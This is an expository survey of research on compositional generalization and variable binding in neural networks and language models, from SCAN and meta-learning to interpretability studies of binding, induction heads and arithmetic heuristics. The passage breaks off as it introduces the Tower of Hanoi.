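Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They first trained each model to imitate the correct outputs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several complete answers and training favours the better ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the better of two reward schemes for reinforcement learning:

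| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, hard tests | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

CFQ scores rose most, from about 20 per cent for Csordás and colleagues' small transformers to more than 80. COGS scores are still below the 86 per cent that a model could reach without handling any new structures. On longer SCAN outputs, models with billions of parameters do little better than the recurrent networks of 2018. However, these models are smaller than the leading models of 2026, and their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

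High scores are also hard to interpret because of *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been public for years, so the internet text used to train a model may include some of the answers. Even if it doesn't, it certainly includes "jump twice" or a similar phrase. SCAN was informative because Lake and Baroni knew exactly which combinations a network had been trained on. *COGITAO* (2025), which introduces a visual test of recombination, notes that leading models can't be controlled in this way because their training data are not public. Contamination can make a model look better at recombining than it is, but it doesn't explain low scores such as those on longer SCAN outputs.

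In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) say that current models are still unreliable at recombining what they know. A *harness* is the software that controls what a language model reads and does. In their preferred harness, the model writes code that divides a long task into short ones, passes each to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. After they trained a model with this harness on short tasks only, it also improved on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The model improved less when it had to read everything itself. Although the long tasks were new as a whole, each copy of the model saw only a small, familiar problem.

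### Practising on invented grammars

In 2018, Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it trained on many different tasks that each followed rules of a similar kind. They tested a version of this idea five years later. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. The method is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, and has five steps:

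1. A program invents a small grammar. Four made-up words each stand for a colour, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange colours.
2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 examples with answers and 10 new questions.
3. The network reads the examples along with a question and writes an answer. It never sees the grammar.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely.
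5. The program invents another grammar, in which the same words mean different things, and the process repeats for 100,000 grammars.

"Dax" may mean red in one grammar and name a function in the next, so storing a meaning for it in the weights doesn't help the network. To answer correctly, the network has to work out the meaning from the examples it is given. In the final test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network a grammar it had not practised.

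They gave the same grammar to 25 people. In one version, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. People then had to answer questions such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", where the answer is blue green red green.

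People answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The network was right 82.4 per cent of the time when its answers were sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes, although this was the most systematic of ten training runs. On questions that needed longer answers than any of the examples, people were right 72.5 per cent of the time and the network 77.8 per cent.

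People and the network also made some of the same kinds of mistake. Giving each word exactly one colour, as if "fep" named a colour too, accounted for 24.4 per cent of people's errors and 56.3 per cent of the network's. Both also sometimes kept the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" meant they should be swapped.

The similarity in overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni replaced about a fifth of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes to match people's success rate. A symbolic model that knew the right grammar and made the same kinds of mistake predicted people's answers as well as the network did. But when people had to guess the meanings of new words without any examples, the network predicted their guesses better than a symbolic model with three fixed biases, though it had also trained on other participants' guesses.

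Lake and Baroni then used a similar method on SCAN and COGS, training the network on versions of the training data with the word meanings shuffled. "Jump" might mean WALK in one round and LOOK in the next. The network's error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On the 18 kinds of word substitution in COGS, the error rate was 0.87 per cent. However, the shuffling treats "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" as interchangeable, and the networks of 2018 had no access to that information.

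### Where the practice stops helping

The same network got every item wrong on SCAN's longer outputs and on the three new structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works only when a new task resembles the practice tasks. They had not set out to show that a network can extend its abilities indefinitely, but critics questioned whether this one had learned to apply rules even within the range it had practised.

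Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network and tested it more closely. It answered 95.2 per cent of the original validation questions correctly. But 178 of the 200 grammars behind those questions used a set of three function types that had already occurred together in training, so the network mostly had to attach new words to a familiar pattern. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word questions to 64.5 per cent on eight-word questions, which were still within the range of lengths used in training. On nine-word questions it was 16.3 per cent.

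The network also had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of rule. During training, every basic word stood for one colour. When new examples implied that "dax" meant blue yellow, the network reproduced all the examples correctly but gave only one colour for "dax" on its own. It still handled new pairings of familiar parts of rules with about 95 per cent accuracy. This suggests that it was fitting new words and parts into patterns it had been trained on.

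Willkomm and colleagues' most damaging test used two familiar functions, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it. The examples showed both functions, including how to use one after the other. They then asked the network about expressions that applied three functions, alternating between the two. When the order was reverse, keep, reverse, the network got none right, and it usually answered as if all three functions were "reverse". Yet when they asked about the inner part and the final step separately, it got both right 98.8 per cent of the time, and a system that applied the rules would only have to combine those two steps.

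Willkomm and colleagues found similar limitations in the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released, so the results don't come from one faulty copy. They conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains open. More varied practice might teach the network to handle three alternating functions, but they argue that this would only add another practised pattern. Their tests could show whether it would do more than that. As they acknowledge, nobody knows how well people would do on the same questions, so the results are stronger evidence that the network lacks a general ability to follow rules than that it behaves differently from people.

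### Whether the ability has to be innate

Marcus argued that people are probably born with machinery for handling variables, though not with particular rules such as "add -ed". His main reason follows from training independence. If a learner without operations over variables can't acquire them from examples, then people must be born with some. The 1999 infant experiment no longer offers much direct support for this.

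The network's practice on many grammars suggests a different explanation, that learners become more systematic through experience. Lake and Baroni note that children also get better at combining functions between infancy and preschool, and that people need years of education to master algebra or programming. But they accept that training on a long series of invented grammars is not a realistic account of childhood. The network went through 100,000 grammars 50 times, with 24 examples and questions for each, so it practised on about 120 million items.

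A defender of innate machinery can also point out that Lake and Baroni credit part of their success to features of the transformer's design such as weight sharing, which Marcus regarded as a way of building in a rule. But the network also needed suitable training, since the same kind of transformer failed almost completely on "jump" when trained in the ordinary way.

Practice can also serve as a model of what is innate. Any set of examples fits many rules, so a learner needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some rules to others. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with the string "1,2 -> 3". One learner might expect "3,4 -> 5" to be valid too because it continues along the number line, while another might expect "3,4 -> 3" because it looks more like the original. A Bayesian model represents these preferences as a *prior*, the probability of each possible rule before the learner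 sees any data.

Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used practice tasks to give a neural network a prior of this kind in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). The tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In this type of meta-learning, the network begins each task from a shared set of starting weights and adjusts them to fit a few examples. The training procedure then changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. After practice, the network could learn a new formal language from a few examples. Unlike Lake and Baroni's network, it still changes its weights when it learns a new task.

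One can compare the starting weights to what a child is born with, and the practice to evolution. If the comparison holds, a learner could have a strong innate preference for rule-like patterns without innate registers or other separate machinery for symbols. The result supports Marcus's view that the starting point matters, but weakens the inference that it must contain symbols. It doesn't show that evolution worked this way, and the researchers still had to choose practice languages that followed rules.

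### Behaviour that no longer singles out symbols

Psychologists used to take three abilities as evidence that the mind uses symbols: combining familiar ideas, producing an unlimited variety of new sentences, and learning quickly from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now show all three well enough to undermine this inference. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have occurred in their training text. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. Larger models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their input.

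Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that networks match people in every respect. Willkomm and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because a network can look systematic on one set of questions and fail on another that combines the steps differently. But people don't always follow rules consistently either. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

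The networks, however, learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, including human language, computer code, mathematics and artificial grammars. Griffiths and colleagues say that networks show these human-like abilities only after such training, and they take this as further support for using symbols to describe the problems that minds solve. A critic could say that the networks got their structure from people whose minds already had it. This is a good objection to treating language models as proof that a mind could develop such structure without help, but a weaker one to using networks as models of children, because children also learn from people who already speak a language.

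The amount of data is a more serious problem. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner experiences roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Language models trained on human amounts of text have much less impressive linguistic abilities. A model that needs trillions of words may end up behaving like a person, but it can't have learned in the same way.

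Children must therefore have some advantage that these models lack, and innate machinery for symbols could be part of it. So could other innate biases, since babies seem ready to track objects and look for causes. Children also see and handle the things that people talk about. Researchers have begun training networks on about as many words as a child hears, and on video recorded from a person's point of view, but Griffiths and colleagues report that these networks still lack strong symbolic abilities.

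## How trained language models bind variables, 2022 to 2026

A network's answers can't show whether it has variables, because a lookup table, a set of rough rules and a symbolic program may all give the same ones. Researchers have therefore started looking inside trained networks for something that behaves like a variable. They have found many examples, though these are often less tidy than a register in a computer.

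### Reading a value and changing it

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks on a counting task. Each network reads a row of D tokens and then a T, and must produce one R for each D before stopping. A programmer would write a program that adds one to a "count" variable for each D, subtracts one for each R, and stops when the count reaches zero.

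To find out whether a network has a variable, researchers first try to read its value from the activations. Because a network may contain information that it never uses, they then run it on two inputs, copy the supposed value from one run into the other, and check whether the behaviour changes as it should. For example, if the variable is the number of Rs left to produce, replacing a 5 with a 2 should make the network produce two more Rs instead of five.

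A variable rarely has a unit to itself, which makes the swap harder. Suppose a network has two units and a second variable, "phase", which is 0 while the network reads and 1 while it responds. The first unit holds count plus phase, and the second holds count minus phase. With a count of 5 and a phase of 1, the units hold 6 and 4. In another run, the count is 2 and the phase is 0, so both units hold 2. Copying one unit from that run into the first would corrupt both variables. But half the sum of the units is the count and half the difference is the phase, so a researcher can change the count to 2 and keep the phase at 1 by setting the units to 3 and 1. Grant and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the network's whole vector and adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

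Grant and colleagues found a single count in recurrent networks that rises and falls like the counter a programmer would write. They call it "graded" because its values lie along a continuum and are not fully separate. The networks were more than 99 per cent accurate in an evaluation that included four quantities missing from training. This is a mild test of generalisation, since a network that counts to ten must pass through nine.

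Shallow transformers solved the same task by going back over all the earlier tokens at each step, in effect adding 1 for every D and subtracting 1 for every R, instead of keeping a count. Seemingly trivial changes to the task could also weaken or destroy the match between a network and the programmer's procedure.

### A circuit that copies

The best-known example of an operation over variables in language models is a copying circuit that depends on an *induction head*. A head is one of the many attention components in a layer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that this head finds an earlier instance of the text's last token and retrieves the token that came after it. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A.

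This is enough to complete "a blicket is a", the phrase that defeated Marcus's version of Elman's network. For simplicity, treat "blicket" as one token:

1. In an early layer, a head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "blicket" now also records that "a" came before.
2. At the second "a", the induction head computes a query that asks which position has "a" before it.
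3. The position of "blicket" matches. If its score is 4 and the other three positions score 0, attention gives it e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 3), or about 95 per cent of the total.
4. The head brings in the vector for "blicket", and the output layer turns it into a prediction.

None of these steps is specific to "blicket". By Marcus's definition, the circuit applies an operation to a variable, "whatever came next last time".

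This works partly because the model shares weights across positions. In Marcus's copying task, the network learned nothing about the fourth digit from training on the first three, but an attention head that learns to copy from the third position can also copy from the thirtieth. The head also applies the same weights to every token, so the match can succeed for a new vector, as it did with the random codes in Geiger and colleagues' sameness tasks.

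But Marcus's limit still applies if a token never occurs in training. The token's input vector is arbitrary, because no example has shaped it. The output layer is a bigger problem. It scores each token in the vocabulary using a separate vector, and a token that never occurs is never the right answer, so training only pushes its score down. Even if attention fetched the correct vector, the model might not produce the token. McCoy and colleagues make a related point about word2vec, an older system that learns a vector for each word. If "queen" were missing from its training text, the vector for "queen" would stay arbitrary, however well organised the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman" were. In practice, language models mostly avoid the problem by splitting new words into familiar fragments.

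### Labels that hold pairs together

A text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to link Bob to Thailand, and copying the next token doesn't help it do that.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models link entities to their attributes with label vectors called binding IDs. The model adds one label to "Alice" and a matching one to "France", and a second pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with the matching label. Adding together all the vectors in a sentence loses track of who did what, but adding labels preserves the pairings because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so "France" and its label stay separate from "Thailand" and its label.

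To test this, they took the average difference between the vectors of the second country and the first over many texts. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap the labels and change nothing else. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, then gave the originally correct answer:

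| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person (per cent) | Questions about the second person (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of labels reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model from two families, although the model used a different method in one question-answering task.

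Their main tests involved only two pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20, and found that labels of this kind were not enough. Researchers had come to think that a model looks up a pair by its place in the list, such as "the second pair". Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished this from two other methods by running a model on two lists:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
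- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copied the vector at the end of the second question into the model's run on the first. If the vector means "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it already points to the answer, the answer should be "pie".

Models used all three methods. Place in the list determined the answer at the beginning and end of a long list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of behaviour, the models relied more on the other two methods, and many errors fell on neighbouring pairs. A formula combining all three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. The pattern held in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

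These models bind pairs, but not the way a computer does. A register in the middle of a computer's memory is as reliable as one at the end, whereas the models represent position less precisely in the middle of a list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people also remember the first and last items of a list best.

### Following a chain of variables

A computer program often sets one variable equal to another, so finding a value can take several steps. If b = 8, q = b and z = q, then z is 8. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of this kind. Each program has 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, and ends with a query for a variable whose value is one to four steps away.

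The network learned in three phases. At first it produced digits roughly at random and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56 per cent as it mostly gave the number on the first or second line, which is often correct because long chains tend to start early in the program. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and it got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right.

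To see how, Wu and colleagues changed the starting number, for instance from 8 to 3, and copied vectors from the altered run into the original one. If copying a vector made the network answer 3, that vector must have been carrying the value. In general, the number moved from one assignment to the next through successive layers. One attention head worked on both the second and third steps, which suggests a reusable operation. In the four-step programs, however, the researchers could not trace the number past the second assignment.

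Wu and colleagues also found separate parts of the vectors for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87 per cent of the time. This is close to what Marcus asked for, a distinction between a variable and its current instance. But the network kept using its early shortcut, so if the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program without passing along the chain. The test also used only letters, digits and chain lengths that had occurred in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could follow a chain of ten.

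### Abstract roles in ABA patterns

Yang and colleagues gave a language model much the same patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Llama3-70B, another model from Meta, saw two examples of ABA or ABB made from random tokens, followed by the first two items of a third. It completed the third correctly 95 per cent of the time. The researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one as an instance of A or of B.
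2. *Symbolic induction heads* use the marks to predict whether A or B comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads* look up which token is A or B in the unfinished example.

Their main test separates a token from its role. "Dog cup dog" follows ABA and "cup dog dog" follows ABB. Both end in "dog", which is A in the first and B in the second. If a head carried only the token, copying its output from one text to the other would change nothing. With the heads in the first two groups, copying it pushed the model towards completing the other pattern. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same result.

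The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the heads that copy literal tokens. But their outputs, and those of the abstraction heads, still carried some information about which tokens were involved, so the abstraction was imperfect.

Yang and colleagues suspected that two features of transformers help such heads to develop. Attention compares vectors directly, and it uses different vectors to find information than to pass it on. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested both ideas by training networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task. They measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network gave the other rule's answer after they swapped its internal code for the role. Removing either feature made little difference, with average flip rates of 100 and about 90 per cent. What mattered was variety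 in the training data:

| Training data | Flip rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, 2 rules | 0 |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5 |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95 |
| 500 or more different tokens, 2 rules | close to 100 |

These figures date from when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With 100 tokens, a network could therefore do the task well by some other method. But much longer training on 50 or 100 tokens eventually raised the flip rate sharply.

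More surprisingly, a plain layered network with no attention also reached 100 per cent when it had 10,000 tokens to learn from. So did a transformer with separate weights at each position for everything except attention. Sharing weights across positions therefore matters less than the copying circuit suggests. These results don't refute Marcus, because every token in the tests had also occurred in training, and he accepted that networks can generalise to new combinations. Even the plain network shared some weights, since it used the same vector for a token in every position and again in its output layer.

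One result goes further than Marcus expected. In his simulation with a switch, a network couldn't apply a rule to a digit it had practised only under another rule. Li and Webb trained some networks on tokens that appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with the roles reversed. Networks with 100 tokens failed, but those with 10,000 succeeded.

### One equation for a network's vectors

The experiments so far each look for one variable at a time. McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky asked in August 2026 whether a single equation could describe how networks encode whole structures. They used Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply each filler's vector by the vector of its role, and added one step:

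vector = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ is the first filler, r₁ is its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's vectors.

In their test, the researchers first decide what the fillers and roles are. They then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output matches the network's vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

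The first tests used small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each role was the letter's position counted from both ends, vectors computed from the equation could replace those of a list-reversing network with at least 99.98 per cent accuracy in all ten training runs. The equation failed when every letter had the same role, so the fit isn't automatic. Roles based on a letter's neighbours, similar to the sound code in the 1986 past-tense model, also did worse than position roles, although there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles.

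McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each, they examined the vector at the full stop that ends a sentence. A separate decoder, trained to recover the words from this vector, did so perfectly for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It did just as well when given the equation's version of the vector, which used the roles subject, verb and object.

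A newly trained decoder might pick up structure that the language model itself does not use, so the next test used the model's own answers. The researchers tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, including turning active sentences into passive ones. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for the whole input except its fixed wording. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The replacement worked best with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and when each token's vector also encoded all the tokens before it.

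If the equation is right, researchers should be able to edit a model's representation of a sentence by addition and subtraction. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtract the product for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the one for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then behaves as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In one task, edits that moved a word in this way worked 98 per cent of the time. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8 per cent of the time. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent. Editing a word's own vector was nearly enough to replace the word, but moving a word also required editing the traces it had left in other words' vectors.

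The network could still have an unrelated code for each pair, such as "scientist as subject", which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about earlier schemes. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then used it to predict the vectors for sentences in which it was. If the codes were unrelated, its predictions for the new pairings would be no better than chance, which is one in six for three words. They were much better than chance for almost all the networks and tasks, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was one exception.

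The network had seen these pairings in training, so the result shows how its codes fit together, not that it can handle new combinations. A network might build orderly codes only for the pairings it was trained on. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be why networks with such codes still fail on tests like COGS, where "hedgehog" appears in a new position.

The method also depends on which roles the researchers choose. A good fit means that the equation captures the information the network needs, but the network's real scheme could be simpler. A good fit also does not explain how the network produces these vectors, since most networks have no built-in step that computes a tensor product.

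### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models appear to do arithmetic without algebraic rules, even though arithmetic seems the most natural place to find them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that many individual neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. They found no general procedure for subtraction.

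When Llama3-8B subtracts, one of its neurons favours answers between 150 and 180. Suppose another favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours answers between 140 and 160. None of these neurons performs subtraction, but 158 is the only number that all three favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough for most of the model's performance. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons were usually present but gave the right answer too little support.

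This is very different from an algebraic rule, which treats all numbers alike. But numbers up to 1,000 are single tokens in Llama3-8B, so the model can't easily work column by column as children do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digits and mentions a rival account in which models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like turning a clock hand. A rotation that works for any number would be much closer to an algebraic rule.

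The partial rules may also be more general than they look. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that served all three forms. When a model solved a calculation in one form but failed in another, copying the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

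Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each form. The repair is less impressive than it sounds, because these neurons promote particular answers, so copying their activity may simply copy the answer. Still, the shared circuit suggests that a model can extract the two numbers from very different texts and process them with the same machinery, even if that machinery is a collection of partial rules.

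### Implementing symbols or approximating them

Marcus counts a network as implementing symbols if its internal states map onto the steps of a reasonable symbolic procedure, and several of these findings come close to that standard. Wu and colleagues' network passes a value from one variable to the next. Llama3-70B marks roles, predicts the next role and looks up the instance of that role. Yang and colleagues think such results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that reasoning needs symbols, but count against the claim that the symbols must be innate.

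The alternative is that the symbolic description is only approximately true, much as Rumelhart and McClelland said of rules in 1986. Positions blur in long lists, role codes retain traces of particular words, shortcuts persist alongside the general method, and about one in ten of McCoy and colleagues' edits fails. McCoy and colleagues favour a position between the two, which Smolensky proposed in 1988 and they call *limitivism*. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as endless training or perfect precision, but never become them, so symbols are a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it.

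Imperfect scores alone don't show which view is right, because an edit may fail when researchers choose slightly wrong roles, and a noisy machine can still implement a program. It matters more whether the leftover differences between a network's vectors and the equation's serve any function. With complicated sentences, McCoy and colleagues' decoder recovered 71 per cent from GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors but 96 per cent from the equation's versions, even though they had trained it on the model's own. They take this as support for limitivism, since the symbolic structure is present but blurred. The result fits a noisy implementation equally well, because removing the differences improved recovery.

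They also suggest that the differences may let networks combine exact structure with looser, statistical knowledge. This could be tested by substituting the equation's vectors in tasks that rely on statistical knowledge, such as judging which of two grammatical sentences is more natural. If the model did as well as before, the differences would be noise, and the case for implementation would be strong. If it still handled grammar correctly but became worse at judging naturalness, the symbols would explain only part of how it works.

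Errors offer another test. Simple noise should affect all instances of a variable about equally, whereas errors from an approximation should depend on which word fills the role. Yang and colleagues suggest that traces of particular words might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. If so, removing those traces should reduce the differences between subjects. If removing them also made the model worse at reasoning, the traces would be part of how it reasons.

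Arithmetic provides limited evidence about variable binding, because a model could bind numbers to variables exactly and then calculate with rough rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests explanations of how models compare measurements, but cautions that such methods can't uniquely identify a model's procedure. The same model may use both heuristics and exact calculation.

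The most direct test of Marcus's definition would use a token absent from the model's training. A researcher could add a random vector to a trained model's input and output tables and see whether the model can bind, move and copy the new token. Adding a new vector would avoid the output layer's bias against unused tokens. An algebraic rule should handle this token as well as any other. If performance fell steadily as the vector became less like the vectors of trained tokens, the model would have learned something that works like a rule only within the region its training covered.

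## Noise, long calculations and changed wording: how robust networks are, 1986 to 2026

Connectionists and defenders of symbols both claim robustness as an advantage, but they mean different things by it. Connectionists usually mean that a network keeps working when its input is noisy or some of its units fail. Robustness can also mean that a calculation stays exact over thousands of steps, which computers are good at. Marcus's criticism is mostly about a third property, that an answer should stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

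### Noise and damage

Since 1986, connectionists have argued that networks get gradually worse when something goes wrong, while symbolic programs fail outright. To see why, suppose a network uses a distributed code that represents each word as a pattern over 100 units, each either on or off, and that the patterns for two words differ in 50 places. If noise flips ten units in one pattern, the result still matches the correct word in 90 places and can't match the other in more than 60, so a network that settles on the closest known pattern will recover the right word. By contrast, an ordinary computer stores the letter A as 01000001, and flipping one digit can turn it into 01000011, which is the letter C.

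The comparison is a little unfair, because 100 units are far more than a network needs to tell a few thousand words apart. An engineer can make a symbolic code redundant too, for instance by storing every digit three times and taking the majority value. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that digital systems constantly lose and flip bits, and seem exact only because they correct these errors. Tolerance of damage therefore comes from redundancy, which both kinds of system can have.

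Hand-written rules had a more serious weakness, usually called brittleness. A rule applies only when its conditions match, so a program with a rule for "What time does the train leave?" may have no answer to "When's the train?" A network trained on many phrasings can treat similar questions alike without anyone listing each one. Smolensky had this weakness in mind when he argued against networks that merely implement symbolic programs. The connectionists were right about brittleness, since language models cope with misspellings and unexpected phrasing far better than hand-written rules did.

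### How small errors add up

In a long calculation, a system that is nearly always right can still fail nearly every time. If each step is 99 per cent accurate and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The table shows the chance of a perfect result (per cent):

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
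| 99% | 90 | 37 | 0.004 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |

Discrete codes remove small errors before they can add up. Suppose a unit holds the value 1 and a network copies it 100 times, with an error of up to 0.01 each time. If the errors are all in the same direction, the value could end up at 0 or 2. A digital circuit resets anything above 0.5 to exactly 1 after every copy, so the error never exceeds 0.01. Resetting can't repair a large error, though, because a value that falls below 0.5 is reset to 0 and the circuit then copies the wrong value.

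Language models do something similar when they generate text. The network's final vector can be slightly off and still lead to the right token, and the text then contains none of that error. But a wrong token also stays in the text, and the model may base later tokens on it.

### Multiplication

In his newsletter essay *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a network with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5 per cent for ChatGPT at the time, but it did worse as the numbers got longer. Marcus pointed out that a pocket calculator would score 100 per cent because it contains an algorithm for multiplication. He concluded that the network had never learned such an algorithm and was generalising by similarity to its training examples. He saw this as the same weakness that he and Pinker had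 identified in models of the past tense thirty years earlier.

But the scores alone don't show that the network lacked a rule. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes about 50 steps, 25 of them single-digit products and the rest carrying and adding. Someone who used this method and slipped on average once in 300 steps would also get about 85 per cent right. With ten-digit numbers, which take about 200 steps, they would get only about 51 per cent. Both accounts therefore predict that scores fall as the numbers get longer.

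The pattern of errors is more informative. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reports that two small language models made more addition mistakes when the numbers had more digits and when the sum involved more carrying. People also make more mistakes on such sums. But Nikankin and colleagues found many partial rules for arithmetic inside models of similar size, and no general procedure. So Marcus's conclusion may well be right for such models, but the evidence for it comes more from their internal workings than from their scores.

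The scores from 2023 are also a poor guide to current models. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks without calculators or other tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on the mathematical and symbolic tasks, although these involve much shorter calculations than a long multiplication. Models that can run code don't need to do the multiplication themselves.

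### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule for solving it is the same for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the solution quickly becomes long.

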